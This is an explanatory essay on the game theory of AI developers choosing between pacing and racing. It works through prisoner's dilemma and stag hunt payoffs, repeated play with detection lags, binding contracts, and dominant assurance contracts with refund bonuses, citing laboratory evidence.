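# Making cooperation individually rational: commitments, shared information and prices among AI developers and other rivals

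## The trap, and what a mechanism has to change

Rivals often do worse when each follows its own interest than they would if all showed restraint. States buy weapons that leave none of them safer, and firms rush a product to market because a competitor might get there first. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as a situation in which all parties would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. Here, cooperating means showing restraint, and defecting means doing what benefits one party but harms the others.

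In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". Pacing means developing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up, and racing means developing them at full speed. The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). But each firm may still think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

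### Two developers

Two AI developers must each choose to pace or race. The payoffs below are illustrative and combine profit with the value of avoiding an accident. Each pair lists the row developer's payoff first.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Developer races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Every entry follows the formula u = 6 + 2r − 5s, where r is 1 if the developer races and 0 if it paces, and s is 1 if the rival races and 0 if the rival paces.

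Racing raises a developer's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does. The developer gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival paces, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for both developers, meaning a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. So both race, and each gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both paced. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice, since a developer that switches to pacing alone drops from 3 to 1. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, because either developer can gain 2 by switching to racing. This 2 is the temptation gain, the amount a party gains by defecting while the others cooperate.

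The term −5s is an externality, a loss that one party's choice imposes on another. A developer deciding whether to race counts the 2 it gains and ignores the 5 its rival loses. The two payoffs total 12 when both pace, 9 when one races and 6 when both race.

Trusting a rival does not make pacing rational in this example. Askell and colleagues take cooperation to be rational when its expected value exceeds that of defection. If a developer believes its rival will pace with probability p, the expected value of pacing is 6p + 1(1 − p) and that of racing is 8p + 3(1 − p). Racing is better by 2 at every value of p, so a developer will race even if it is certain that its rival will pace. Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

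### Larger groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate incentive. He held that this is true even when they all agree on the goal and the means, contrary to the common assumption that a shared interest is enough to make people act. He concluded that labour unions in most circumstances need some form of compulsory membership to survive.

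Olson partly exempted small groups. They often manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the smaller members tend to leave the burden to the larger ones. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it is closer to this exception than to the rule. But even the two players in the example above are trapped. Small numbers can still help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if two parties can coordinate on whether they act together, neither can free ride by enjoying the other's restraint while contributing none. For the two developers, such coordination would rule out the lopsided outcomes and leave a choice between 6 and 3.

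*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Hardin (1968), gave the best-known example of the problem, a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the benefit, while the whole group shares the damage from overgrazing (Wikipedia, *Tragedy of the commons*). The essay opens with the nuclear arms race, which two weapons experts had judged to have no technical solution. Hardin proposed a social remedy, "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon".

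Elinor Ostrom objected that people who share a resource often govern it themselves. Her book *Governing the Commons* describes local communities that set rules for access to a shared resource without regulation from above. Because these communities had rules, her cases are consistent with Hardin's reasoning about an unregulated pasture, but they count against the assumption that only an outside authority can supply the rules. Rivals may therefore be able to write their own.

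Cooperation that benefits rivals may not benefit outsiders. Olson's examples of groups with a common interest include the members of a cartel, who all want higher prices. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, but it benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from solving that problem. The payoff table counts only the two developers, so a move from 3 each to 6 each could come with a gain or a loss for everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the incumbents and their profits.

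OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) offers a partial answer, in which developers "cooperate" by taking appropriate precautions and continue to compete. This works well for an agreement to test systems before release but less well for pacing, because AI firms compete partly on how fast capabilities improve. The case for pacing as a public good has to rest on the harm that racing does to people outside the agreement.

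### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Now suppose that the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and that a developer racing alone suffers enough from the danger it creates that its payoff falls from 8 to 5. The other payoffs stay the same. Against a rival that races, racing still yields 3 and pacing 1, because the danger exists either way.

Mutual pacing is now an equilibrium, because a developer that switches to racing alone gets 5 instead of 6. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too. This game is a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a choice between trust and a sure gain. If a developer believes its rival will pace with probability p, it expects 6p + 1(1 − p) from pacing and 5p + 3(1 − p) from racing, so it paces if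 p is above two thirds. At even odds, it expects 3.5 from pacing and 4 from racing, so it races, although it would much prefer that both paced.

The two games call for different remedies. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that agreements in coordination games, such as the stag hunt, are generally self-enforcing and need no monitoring, because whoever departs from the agreement harms itself. The parties lack confidence in each other. A promise alone may not supply it, because even a developer that intends to race would promise to pace, since it gets 5 if its rival believes the promise and paces, and only 3 if the rival races. Evidence of what the other is doing is more useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence changes nothing until something also removes the temptation gain. Askell and colleagues observe that every adjustment that solves the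 prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

They list five factors that favour cooperation: trust, a better outcome when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a party that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a party that defects alone, and a worse outcome when both defect. The last factor does not secure cooperation by itself. If the payoff from mutual racing in the original table falls from 3 to 0, a developer prefers to pace when its rival is sure to race, but it still races against a rival that paces, for a payoff of 8 instead of 6. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. This is the game of chicken, which *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, associates with brinkmanship. Warnings that a race will end badly for everyone therefore support mutual pacing only if they also persuade a developer that racing alone would be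 bad for it.

Researchers disagree about which game AI rivals are playing. *GT-HarmBench* treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. It adds that no realistic commitment could change the relative payoffs once a state's survival is at stake. If that is right, the classification matters a great deal, because cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma at those stakes would be close to hopeless.

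In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the answer depends on how costly each state believes a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. When the perceived cost is low, racing is the only stable outcome, especially if the rivals are nearly level. Higher costs can produce the stag hunt, and very high ones make pausing the best choice for both. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar progression for profit-maximising firms, where racing is at first the only equilibrium, then both racing and pacing are equilibria, and finally only pacing is. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of a risk that nobody can yet measure. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on expert surveys.

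Because the game depends on what each developer believes, the two may be playing different games. One developer that doubts the danger is enough to undo pacing, even if the other is thoroughly alarmed. If one expects 8 from racing alone and the other expects 5, the more optimistic developer races whatever its rival does. The worried rival knows this, compares the 3 it would get from racing too with the 1 it would get from pacing alone, and also races.

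There may also be no trap. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Game theorists call this Deadlock, because within a single round both players do better by being unsafe. The game becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. A player expects a total of 59 if both always choose the safe option, and 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster if both always choose the unsafe one. Restraint is therefore better for the pair only if the risk exceeds about 13%. Below that level, mutual restraint produces no surplus to share, so no rule can make it worthwhile for both players.

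### Complying and joining

In mechanism design, economists start with a desired outcome and look for rules that would lead self-interested parties to produce it, even when those parties hold private information or can act unobserved. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz's work from 1960 onwards. His fellow Nobel laureate Myerson writes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) that changing a society's coordination mechanism "effectively changes the game that its members will play".

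An arrangement can be "individually rational" in two senses. It meets the incentive constraint if a party inside it does at least as well by complying as by cheating. It meets the participation constraint if a party does at least as well by joining as by staying out. Mechanism design uses "individual rationality" only for the second. What a party gets by staying out, its outside option, depends on what the others do once it has refused to join.

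An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. If the two developers sign a bare promise to pace, joining looks attractive because each could get 6 instead of 3, but a signatory that cheats gets 8. With a penalty of 3 for any signatory that races, cheating on a rival that paces brings 8 − 3 = 5, less than the 6 from complying, so the incentive constraint holds. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that both will sign. If one developer has bound itself to pace regardless, the other does best to stay outside and get 8. If the agreement instead takes effect only once both have signed, with the same penalty, refusing leads back to mutual racing and a payoff of 3, so joining is better.

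Satisfying both constraints can mean losing some trades that would benefit both sides, as Myerson shows with a sale. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and only its holder knows it. A mediator proposes to split the difference whenever trade would benefit both. A seller who values the object at $0 then expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80, so he lies. The mediator can discourage this by giving an eager trader (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100) more of the gain from trading with a reluctant one (a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20). But the whole gain from such a trade is $20, and if the eager trader gets more than that, the reluctant one would trade at a loss and refuses. The mediator therefore has to let some of these sales fail. Under the best plan that treats the two sides alike,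 one in six of them fails, so a mutually beneficial trade is lost in one out of every twelve cases.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that when participation is voluntary and a project needs unanimous consent, the probability of funding a public good tends to zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that they could all gain. The Academy cautiously links this result to the fact that English villages enclosed open fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

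### The terms open to change

A mechanism can alter the two developers' choice through any of the following.

- Future losses: if the developers meet again, racing today can cost them later rounds at 6.
- Enforceability: a binding contract can rule out racing alone, which leaves a choice between 6 and 3.
- Transfers: a payment of more than 2, conditional on pacing, outweighs the temptation gain.
- Penalties: an expected fine of more than 2 makes racing the worse choice.
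- Prices: a charge of 5 for racing makes a developer bear the harm it does to its rival.
- Information: evidence that the rival is pacing can settle a stag hunt, and evidence of cheating tells the enforcer whom to fine.
- Membership: rules about who must join before anyone is bound can lower the outside option from 8 to 3.

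## Repeated play and the threat of renewed racing

AI developers choose their speed again every month, and each can react to what the other did before. A developer that races today may face a rival that races from then on. The prospect of those later losses can outweigh the gain from racing while the rival holds back, even without a contract or outside enforcer.

### When the threat is enough

Suppose the two developers play the game in the payoff table in every period, with no fixed end. Each multiplies the value of next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is high if the developer is patient and expects the rivalry to continue. Getting 6 in every period is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + ..., which adds up to 6/(1 − δ).

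Both developers follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either has raced. Against this rule, a developer that races gets 8 once and 3 in every later period. Pacing is at least as good if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/5. The cheater gains 2 at once and loses 3 in every period after that, and at δ = 2/5 the two sums are equal.

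The threat is credible because mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium of the single round. But after a lapse, both developers would still prefer to forgive and return to payoffs of 6 each, so the threat does little to deter a developer that expects forgiveness.

A milder rule avoids this problem. After a lapse, the cheater paces for one period while the wronged developer races, and then both pace again. If the cheater refuses, the penance starts over. The wronged developer gets 8 during the penance, so it has no reason to waive it. The cheater gains 2 now and loses 5 in the next period, when it gets 1 instead of 6, so it has no incentive to cheat if 5δ ≥ 2, which is again δ ≥ 2/5. Under the same condition it has no incentive to refuse its penance, since refusing also gains it 2 at once and loses it 5 a period later. Both rules still punish racing with more racing, and people outside the arrangement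 may bear part of the danger.

### Cheating that goes unnoticed

So far the rival has learned of the cheating after one period. Now let the detection lag, the time between a defection and its discovery, be L periods. The cheater gets 8 in each of those periods and 3 in every period afterwards. As a weighted average per period, this is worth 8 − 5δ^L, against 6 for pacing, so the threat works only if

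δ^L ≥ 2/5.

At δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.43 for a lag of 8 periods and 0.39 for a lag of 9, so the rival must find out about cheating within 8 periods. At δ = 0.8 it has 4 periods, and at δ = 0.5 only one. How long this is in calendar time depends on the length of a period. If a developer's discount factor is 0.9 per quarter, a rival that takes two years to discover cheating can still deter it, but if the discount factor is 0.9 per month, the rival must discover it within eight months.

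As the detection lag shrinks towards zero, δ^L approaches 1, so the condition holds even for a very impatient developer.

### Many possible outcomes, and two ways to lose them all

Grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem. As the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette summarise it in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), any feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by departing from its plan at any point, even after someone has cheated, so the plans contain no empty threats. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the one a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For each of the two developers, that guaranteed payoff is 3, because a developer that races never gets less.

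Repetition makes mutual pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because the theorem also covers many other outcomes. The developers could race forever. They could take turns racing, for an average of 4.5 each. One could race in every other period while its rival always paces, for averages of 7 and 3.5. The rival would accept this because open racing would leave it with 3.

The threat of renewed racing fails if both developers know when the game will end. If it ends after period 10, racing in period 10 cannot be punished later, so both race. Nothing they do in period 9 can change that, so they race in period 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

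A decisive win would have much the same effect as a closing date, which few industries have. Suppose that each period of unnoticed racing gives the cheater a chance w of gaining a lead its rival can never answer, after which the winner keeps getting 8 per period. The rival can then punish the cheater only if it finds out before the cheater has won, so the condition becomes (δ(1 − w))^L ≥ 2/5. With δ = 0.9 and w = 10%, the longest detection lag the arrangement can survive falls from 8 periods to 4. If one period of racing is certain to win, no discount factor is high enough to deter cheating.

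Whether anyone could win an AI race in this sense is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the race to artificial general intelligence, argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how likely a win must be before a state would break an agreement. If winning is worth at most 1.5 times the cooperative outcome, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 on winning, or a 74% chance (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is roughly 1). The paper warns that this result is very sensitive to the value of the prize. For states that value territory and resources in proportion to their amount, it puts the prize at 2 to 10 times the cooperative outcome. By the same arithmetic, the necessary chance of winning falls to 56% if the prize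 is worth 2 times as much and 11% if it is worth 10 times as much, so an agreement between states that value the prize that highly would be very fragile.

### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

The theory allows both cooperation and defection above the threshold, so only observation can show which one people settle on. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students at New York University play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After every round, a computer continued the game with a fixed probability of either 1/2 or 3/4, which served as δ. Each student played between 23 and 77 of these games, each with a randomly drawn partner.

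In one version, mutual cooperation paid 40 points, mutual defection 25, defecting on a cooperator 50 and cooperating alone 12. The threshold for these payoffs is 0.4, the same as for the two developers. Both continuation probabilities exceed it, but over all games students cooperated in the opening round 18.7% of the time when δ was 1/2 and 61.1% of the time when it was 3/4.

The threshold applies when a player is sure that the other uses grim trigger. A player who is unsure must also weigh the loss from cooperating alone. Suppose a developer thinks that its rival will either use grim trigger or always race. At δ = 1/2, the developer does better by following grim trigger only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. At δ = 3/4, the probability need only be above two ninths. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice when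 the rival is equally likely to use either strategy. For the two developers, this requires δ to be at least 4/7, compared with the earlier threshold of 2/5. In the students' game, the risk-dominance threshold was 0.61, between the two continuation probabilities.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, confirms the pattern on a larger scale. By their seventh game, people opened with cooperation 14% of the time when it could not be an equilibrium, 49% of the time when it could, and 56% of the time when it was also risk dominant. Some games in which cooperation was risk dominant still produced little of it. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was the better choice even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

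People also behaved much as the theory of threats assumes. Most play fitted one of three rules: always defect, grim trigger, or tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found more cooperation in games with a random ending than in games of the same expected length with a known last round.

The effect of δ was weak among beginners and grew with practice, which is discouraging for AI developers because they get no practice races. For one typical set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first game and about 61 points in the fifteenth. In the 2011 experiment, students playing their very first games cooperated less when another round was more likely, with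 54% cooperation at δ = 1/2 and 37% at δ = 3/4. However, developers have far more time to think, and far more to lose, than students who took home about $26.

### A race with a shared hazard

In these games, only the players' memories carry over from one round to the next. In an AI race, capabilities also accumulate, and the danger may accumulate with them. Fudenberg and Koh model both with two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

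There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) usually rises with the distance above the threshold and never falls. Pacing in this model means moving along the threshold at speed g.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). The firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. The firms discount future profit at a rate r, so a higher r means they are less patient.

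The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual, changing hazard. Two cutoffs then divide the possible cases.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing mutual racing with mutual pacing. Profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at only g(α − β) when both pace, but mutual pacing carries no risk. Pacing together therefore reduces each firm's growth by (1 − g)(α − β), and is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is at least that large. Below the cutoff no promise to pace can last, because a firm that races forever is guaranteed at least the mutual-racing payoff. Its rival cannot go faster than 1, and so cannot make the competition or the danger any worse than under mutual racing.

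The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down to g. If its rival will race no matter what, the leader slows down willingly only when the effective hazard is above this cutoff. The gap between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β, is what a firm gains when its rival also slows down.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the worked case | Equilibria |
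|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting mutual pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

Below 0.5 the firms are in a Deadlock, where both do better by racing. Between the cutoffs they are in something like a stag hunt, and the table no longer contains a prisoner's dilemma.

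The reason is that each firm sees the other's speed and can respond at once. This is the case of zero detection lag in the two-developer example, where δ^L is 1 and the threat always works. Fudenberg and Koh prove a matching result for grim trigger. Provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each earns at least as much from it as from mutual racing. This limit on the hazard keeps the threat credible, because if the hazard is too high, continuing to race after a lapse would hurt the punishing firm. Above the upper cutoff, however, the firms do not need the threat to sustain pacing.

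### Why one firm cannot simply slow down

In the worked example, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so both equilibria exist. If both firms pace forever from a tie at the threshold, each gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448 if both race.

Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, while its rival has 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold until the rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins it, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The short safe period doesn't make up for the lost lead. If the rival instead starts to pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown gives the leader about 0.370, comfortably more than racing.

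The leader's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to pace after catching up. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it puts that probability above about 17%. This is a modest requirement, but it rises steeply with the lead. At a lead of 0.1, the leader earns 35% more than its rival. At 0.2, it earns 82% more, and the required probability is 48%. At 0.3, it earns about two and a half times as much, and it would rather race even if it were certain that the rival would pace after catching up.

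In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. A leader already far above the threshold may refuse to wait, because its existing capabilities would keep creating risk during the pause and it would give up growth for a long time before it was safe. Pacing is easier to start when the firms are close together and near the threshold than when one is far ahead and well beyond it.

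Faster safety progress can stop perpetual racing from being an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 above the threshold, for example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8, which is below the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that greater patience and higher risk also favour pacing. But where risk rises from zero in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

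### Hidden internal models

Real developers use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by assuming that a new model becomes public, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival starts racing on discovering this but never closes the gap, because neither firm can exceed a speed of 1.

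Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff, it survives at any lag. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on the lag. If the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing survives there up to a maximum lag L* and fails at longer lags. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at any lag.

Suppose α, β, g and r are the same as in the worked case, but the hazard is a constant 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. Secret racing is then worth about 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), and pacing is worth 0.4. The formula for secret racing has the same shape as 8 − 5δ^L in the two-developer example, with e^(−2.4L) in place of δ^L. L* is the lag at which the two payoffs are equal, about 0.61. With a hazard of 0.7, L* drops to about 0.20, and as the hazard approaches 1.0, L* grows without limit. These lags are in the model's own units of time and do not translate into months.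 In the model, though, firms that are only moderately worried about disaster need to find out what is happening in each other's laboratories much sooner than firms that are badly frightened. Having outside evaluators work within the companies is one way to shorten the lag.

### How far the model reaches

The model has two firms. If there is also a third, it catches up when the two leaders slow down, so their restraint is worthwhile only if the third firm then stops too. The leaders have to guess whether it will, and they have to make the same guess about each additional firm.

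The model also assumes that an accident at either firm ruins both, so self-interest already gives each a strong reason to take care. A firm that expects to survive its rival's accident, or its own, faces a lower effective hazard and may fall into the racing region. The firms in the model consider only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about others' losses.

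Those losses to others account for more of the problem when the risk of catastrophe is lower, so ending the rivalry would then leave more of it unsolved. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two causes of excessive speed, the contest between laboratories and the hazard that each imposes on the rest. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest before the hazard closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If the chance is 25%, that share falls to 69%. The share also depends on which cause is removed first, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for only 44% of the gap in the 25% case.

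The model holds the speed of safety progress, g, fixed, but real developers can influence it. They could spend more on safety research, though each might prefer to leave the expense to the other. If that research depends on access to more capable models, pacing could slow it, which would lower g and raise both cutoffs.

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the theory does not predict which one the firms will reach. The laboratory results suggest that it will often be racing unless pacing is attractive even to a firm with serious doubts about its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a firm that stops cannot start again, looks more closely at such doubts and at the speed of monitoring. When the hazard is constant between the cutoffs and the firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh also find an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns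 racing beyond the safety threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. The threat of an all-out race sustains this dangerous arrangement in the same way that it would sustain a safe one.

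## Contracts and conditional commitments

The threat of renewed racing works only if the rivals are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other and find out about cheating in time. An enforceable contract can secure pacing even between developers that deal with each other only once, if each side's promise depends on the other's.

If a developer promises unconditionally to pace, its rival has an incentive to race and get 8. The developer that promised then gets 1, less than the 3 it would have got by promising nothing.

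A contract that binds the developers only once both have signed prevents either from racing alone. If both sign, each gets 6. If either refuses, both race and each gets 3, so neither developer can lose by signing.

One binding promise is enough if the developers act in turn. Suppose developer A binds itself to copy developer B, and B moves first. B gets 6 by pacing or 3 by racing, so it paces. A's promise has to be binding because, once B has paced, A would get 8 by racing. B needs no contract because it has already moved. This sequence is harder to arrange for pacing than for a single decision, since a developer that paces today can start racing tomorrow.

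Even the two-sided contract can fail if each developer expects the other to refuse. Neither then gains by signing, and a small cost of signing makes refusal the better choice. With legal fees of 0.1, a developer that signs alone gets 2.9 instead of 3. But it risks only 0.1 for a possible gain of 3, so it should sign if it thinks the chance of the other signing is above 1 in 30.

### What makes a promise binding

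The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. One of his examples is a company's right to be sued, without which nobody would lend it money or rely on its contracts. Similarly, a developer can make a credible promise not to race if its rival could sue it for breaking that promise. The damages would have to exceed the temptation gain of 2, and a court would have to enforce the deal, which it might refuse to do because an agreement between competitors to slow down can look like a cartel.

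Developers that do not trust a common court could use deposits instead. Each could hand 3 to an escrow agent, who returns the money only to a developer that has paced. A developer that races then gains 2 but forfeits 3, so pacing is dominant once both have paid in. The deposit has to grow with the prize, though, so a sum that deters racing this year may be too small next year.

A developer could also delegate the decision to a trustee with fixed instructions, like Schelling's negotiator who sends an agent with no authority to concede. This binds the developer only while it cannot replace the trustee or change the instructions.

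Software might make commitments harder to abandon. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes that AI developers form a consortium and register their plans before every major training run. Each developer would publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed digital record that it could not alter later, covering the model's architecture, its size and the computing power for the run. The developer could then prove, without revealing the design, that it had kept to the plan. A verified breach would trigger sanctions within 72 hours, including loss of access to the models that members share.

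Someone still has to establish that a breach occurred. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheating developer 80% of the time, yet the proof sketch for stable cooperation relies on a theorem for perfect monitoring. Losing access to the shared models would also hurt the most advanced developer least, since it has the least to learn from the others.

### Assurance contracts and failure bonuses

With more than two parties, each has to worry about whether enough others will take part. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates this with a town that needs a dike. A resident gains 900 if he helps and the dike is high enough, gains 950 if the others build it without him, and loses 100 if he helps but the dike turns out too low. So he has reason to stay at home both because his effort may be wasted and because he may get the dike anyway.

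An assurance contract deals with the first reason. Work starts only if enough people have signed up, so nobody's work is wasted. If the contract requires every resident to sign, it also deals with the second, because one refusal means no dike. Everybody signing is then an equilibrium. But if two or more people refuse, none of them can get the dike built by signing alone, so those outcomes are equilibria too. A town of 25 has more than 33 million equilibria, and it gets its dike in only one of them.

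Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, under which people who sign up receive a payment if the project fails. Suppose a project needs all ten members of a group to pay 10 each, and each member values the project at 15. The table shows what one member gains.

| | The other nine all contribute | Someone else abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes, with a plain refund | 5 | 0 |
| Contributes, with a refund and a bonus of 1 | 5 | 1 |
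| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

With plain refunds, a person who expects failure has no reason to contribute, so failure remains an equilibrium. The bonus makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do, so all ten contribute and the organiser never pays it. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a bank deposit guarantee, which costs nothing because it prevents runs.

The same device would remove the doubt about signing in the two-developer example. A government or foundation could promise 0.5 to any developer that signs if the other refuses. Even after legal fees of 0.1, signing alone would bring 3.4 instead of 3. The sponsor can't be too generous, however. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) show in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* that the project always goes ahead in equilibrium as long as the total bonus is no larger than the project's net value, which is 50 in the ten-person example.

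Contributing is no longer a dominant strategy if the project needs fewer than all ten people to contribute. Suppose nine contributions of 10 each are enough. A person who expects the other nine to contribute gets 15 by abstaining and 5 by contributing. In some equilibria, exactly nine people still contribute and the tenth rides free, but the contract doesn't determine who rides free. If all ten decide independently and contribute with the same probability, that probability is about 85% in equilibrium. The project then gets at least nine contributors only about 53% of the time, compared with 43% under plain refunds.

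Tabarrok notes that if the organiser can exclude people who don't pay, as a toll gate does on a bridge, contributing is again the dominant strategy, however many people the project needs. AI developers could likewise share joint safety research only with members of a pact, but non-members would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe.

The contract also depends on knowing what people would pay. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) recounts Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that each person gains by pretending to value a public good less than he does. Tabarrok first assumes that everyone's valuation is known, then that each is private and drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. With private valuations, the organiser's best plan for a large group is to require about half of the people to accept, and this plan succeeds only half the time.

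A dominant assurance contract also raises little money. In Tabarrok's formula, the organiser's expected income, net of bonuses, is the valuation of the most reluctant person who accepts, times the number of acceptances required, times the chance of getting exactly that number. For 100 people this is about 0.5 × 50 × 0.08 = 2, although the project is worth 50 to them on average. For 10,000 people it is about 20, although the project is worth 5,000 to them on average. The formula makes income grow only with the square root of the group's size, although Tabarrok describes it as proportional to the size. The LessWrong critique *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts cannot raise much unless the organiser can find many people whose valuations are reliably above some floor.

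### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested failure bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars towards a project, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in. Each student's private valuation was a random number between 20 and 100, so the average project was worth 600 to its group, and every project was worth funding. If a project failed, students got their pledges back. In two versions, they also got a bonus of 20%, either on all their pledges or only on those from the first minute.

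| | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | none |
| Bonus on all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| Bonus on early pledges | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses clearly helped, but the difference in funding rates between them could be due to chance. A smaller bonus of 10% on early pledges, the same proportion as the bonus of 1 in the ten-person example, helped much less, with groups funding 44 of 90 projects.

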